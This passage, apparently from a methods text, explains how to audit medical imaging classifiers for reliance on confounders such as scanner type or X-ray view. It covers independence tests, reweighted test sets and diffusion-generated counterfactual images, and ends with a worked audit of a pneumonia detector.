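In a causal task with a common cause, a sound model's predictions are independent of A overall but not among cases with the same Y. In the linear example with the arrow reversed, the right input was smoking minus its age-related part, X − 0.7A. This input has the same correlations as the residualised scan, so its partial correlation with age is also −0.38. Testing for independence among cases with the same Y would therefore reject a correct model, so the analyst should test for independence from age overall.

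The two tests give similar results when A and Y are only weakly linked. Spisak also tested a model that predicts intelligence scores from brain scans, arguably a causal task, and found that its predictions depended on the date of each person's scan. Scan date explained only 3% of the variation in the scores, so testing the predictions without conditioning on Y would have given much the same result.

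### Changing the link in the test data

Independence tests can reveal a problem, but they don't measure how much accuracy the model could lose because of it. We can measure this by resampling or reweighting the test patients so that the link between A and Y changes while the prevalence stays the same. *Pulling Up by the Causal Bootstraps* (2021) uses one test set with the training link, one with no link, one with the link reversed, and one from a hospital that was not in the training data. A model that relies on the confounder does well only where the training link holds, while a model that does not rely on it performs about equally well on all four sets, except perhaps the one from the new hospital, where other differences can lower its accuracy.

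With more test sets, we can plot accuracy against the strength of the link. Makar and D'Amour used six test sets and summarised each model by the gap between its highest and lowest average error. They also resampled the test patients 1,000 times to estimate how uncertain each result was.

A curve that gets worse as the link weakens and reverses means that the model still uses the confounder as it did in training. A curve that improves suggests that the adjustment overcorrected. In the linear example, the error of the residualised model with the old coefficient fell from 0.80 to 0.49 as the correlation went from 0.6 to −0.6. Both models depend on A, even though the second model's error falls.

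A flat curve can still hide a problem if the test sets change the sick and healthy groups together. Suppose 30% of patients are sick, and women make up the same share of the sick as men do of the healthy. A model misses 10% of sick women and 31% of sick men, and wrongly flags 5% of healthy women and 14% of healthy men. If that share is 100%, the error is 0.3 × 10% + 0.7 × 14% = 12.8%. If it is 0%, the error is 0.3 × 31% + 0.7 × 5% = 12.8%. The error is the same at every share in between, so the curve is flat even though the model misses sick men about three times as often as sick women. Varying the share of women among the sick while keeping the healthy group fixed would reveal this.

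Reversing the link also puts most of the weight on the rarest patients. If the test data contain 15 sick men, the accuracy on the reversed set depends mainly on those 15. Because we only resample the same images, the curve cannot show what would happen if the disease looked different elsewhere.

### Changing only the confounder in an image

A model that satisfies separation could still give an individual patient a different result if A were different. Researchers have started to test this on X-rays by using a generative model to produce the image with A changed.

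Xing, Rasal and colleagues did this for the X-ray's view in *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models* (2026). In a PA view, the patient stands and the beam passes from back to front. In an AP view, it passes from front to back, often because the patient is too ill to stand. Their generator takes an X-ray with the recorded view and the patient's recorded sex, age and diagnosis, and works backwards to a noise pattern that would produce that image. It then regenerates the image from the same noise with a different view, which should keep the patient's anatomy the same.

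In September 2026 they reported a test on ten networks that detect fluid around the lungs. They selected each network's training data so that the link between view and fluid ranged from weak to very strong across the ten. At the strongest level, 81% of PA images showed fluid, compared with 0.6% of AP images. Switching the view changed 11% of predictions at the weakest level and 47% at the strongest. All ten networks had an AUC between 0.72 and 0.84 on real images. Flipping the images, shifting them slightly or changing their contrast did not produce the same rise, so the networks were not just reacting to any edit.

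This is good evidence that the test can detect a shortcut even when the AUC makes it look mild, but it does not show exactly what an ordinary test split would hide. At the strongest link between view and outcome, a model that used only the view would have an AUC of 0.96 on images with the same link. The networks scored far lower, so the link was probably weaker in the test images than in the training images. On a split that shared the bias, the AUC might well have risen with the shortcut.

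The size of the effect also varies. In a second experiment with three levels, Xing and colleagues found these results for ordinary training:

| Link between view and fluid in training | Predictions changed by switching the view | AUC on real images | Difference in AUC between the two views |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 7% | 0.84 | 0.08 |
| Medium | 25% | 0.82 | 0.06 |
| Strong | 59% | 0.70 | 0.08 |

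At the strong level, the change rate varied by about 20 percentage points between training runs.

### How far to trust generated images

A changed prediction is evidence of a shortcut only if the edit changed nothing else that matters. Xing and colleagues checked their generator with separate classifiers. The generator successfully switched the X-ray view in more than 99% of images. But a classifier for fluid agreed with the patient's original status in only 73% of these images, compared with 83% after an edit to age. That classifier also makes mistakes on real X-rays, so the gap does not prove that switching the view altered the fluid, but some predictions may have changed because it did.

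The measured success rate also depends on the classifier. When the researchers edited the fluid itself, six classifiers judged the same images, and their estimates of how often the edit had worked ranged from 32% to 47%. The classifiers ranked the competing generators in nearly the same order, so these scores are better for comparing generators than for measuring how reliable one is. The noise pattern should contain no information about the view, but a simple model could predict the view from it with an AUC of 0.97. Like other methods of this kind, the generator also assumes that there are no unrecorded confounders, which cannot be confirmed from the images and labels.

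*RoentMod* (2025) notes that image editors guided by written instructions can invent features and that radiologists have not evaluated their output enough.

In *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals*, Rahman, Islam and colleagues (2026) used a generator in which each of seven features that dermatologists look for in a mole has its own control. Turning up the control for irregular pigmentation raised a separate classifier's score for that feature by 3.2 standard deviations, but raised its score for a bluish-white veil by 7.2. If a melanoma model responds to this edit, we cannot tell which of the two features it uses.

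They then ran the audit on classifiers they had each trained to detect one known feature. It failed for the veil because the training images with and without a veil differed more in their blood vessels than in the veil. After they paired images that matched on the other six features, the audit identified the right feature for all 16 classifiers, which covered four of the seven features.

They also audited 18 classifiers trained on shuffled labels, which had nothing real to learn. Some of these also responded significantly to the edits, so statistical significance alone was not convincing evidence. The melanoma models' response to pigmentation was convincing because it was about four times as large as the shuffled classifiers' response on a comparable scale.

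An analyst checking whether a network relies on a confounder can make the same two comparisons. The edit should change nearly every prediction of a network trained to detect the confounder, but few predictions of a network trained on data where the confounder and the disease are unrelated.

### Errors by group and at new sites

Comparing a model's performance for women and men by AUC, the usual measure, can miss a shortcut completely. If a model adds the same amount to every woman's score, the order of scores within each sex does not change, so the AUC within each sex stays the same. In the second experiment by Xing and colleagues, the difference in AUC between the two views stayed between 0.06 and 0.08 while the share of changed predictions rose from 7% to 59%.

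We should therefore compare the groups on the share of sick patients the model misses and the share of healthy patients it wrongly flags, at the threshold doctors will use. Makar and D'Amour compare the average scores of women and men with the same diagnosis, which also reveals a constant shift in scores between the groups.

A model can perform differently across groups without using a shortcut. Makar and D'Amour give the example of heart conditions that look very different on the heart tracings of children and adults. A model may be less accurate for children because their tracings are harder to read, and adjusting for age would not change that. A shortcut, by contrast, usually causes fewer missed cases but more false alarms in the group where the disease was common in training.

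Of these checks, only testing at a new hospital can expose a confounder nobody recorded. But a drop in accuracy there may also come from a different scanner or sicker patients, and a good result means little if the new hospital selects patients the same way as the old one. The analyst should also apply the Bayes correction for prevalence before comparing error rates, to avoid mistaking label shift for a failed adjustment.

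### An audit in which the checks disagree

Suppose a hospital has a model that detects pneumonia on chest X-rays, and its analysts have adjusted the features for the type of scanner. Staff use a bedside scanner for patients too ill to leave the ward, who make up 80% of those with pneumonia and 20% of those without. The test set has 1,000 patients, 300 of them with pneumonia, and the model flags anyone who scores above 0.

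Several results look reassuring. The model is wrong for only 13% of the test patients, and its error is also 13% at a second hospital. Its AUC is 0.92 on both bedside X-rays and the others. Using a generator to switch the scanner type changes 12% of predictions, about the same as the 11% that Xing and colleagues found at their weakest level.

But the partial correlation between the scores and the scanner type, given the diagnosis, is 0.20. With 1,000 patients, chance would almost never produce a value this large. The errors differ by scanner too:

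| | Bedside scanner | Fixed scanner |
|---|---|---|
| Sick patients missed | 25 of 240 (10%) | 14 of 60 (23%) |
| Healthy patients flagged | 32 of 140 (23%) | 59 of 560 (11%) |

We can calculate the error for any link between scanner and disease from these four rates. It is 13.0% with the training link, 16.8% with no link, and 20.5% if 20% of the sick and 80% of the healthy had bedside X-rays. The last figure has a standard error of about 2.4 points, so the rise is unlikely to be due to chance.

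The analysts should conclude that the model still uses the scanner as a sign of pneumonia. All the unfavourable results are consistent with scores about half a standard deviation higher on bedside X-rays. Such a shift would not change the AUC for each scanner, and testing at a second hospital would not reveal it if that hospital also used bedside scanners for its sickest patients.

The 12% change rate is harder to interpret, because Xing and colleagues' figure comes from a different network, generator and confounder. For comparison, the analysts train the same network on data where scanner and disease are unrelated. If the same edits change only 4% of that network's predictions, the 12% adds to the other evidence of a shortcut.

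The analysts' next step depends on where doctors will use the model. Removing the whole shift would make the error about 16% whatever the link between scanner and disease, which is worse than the current 13% at this hospital but better than the 20.5% the model could reach elsewhere. If the hospital plans to share the model, the analysts should find out why the adjustment removed too little. The shift is about the same in sick and healthy patients, which could mean that staff recorded the wrong scanner for some of them. After correcting the records and refitting the regression, the analysts should repeat the audit on new patients, because a model revised until it passes on these 1,000 may have passed by chance.
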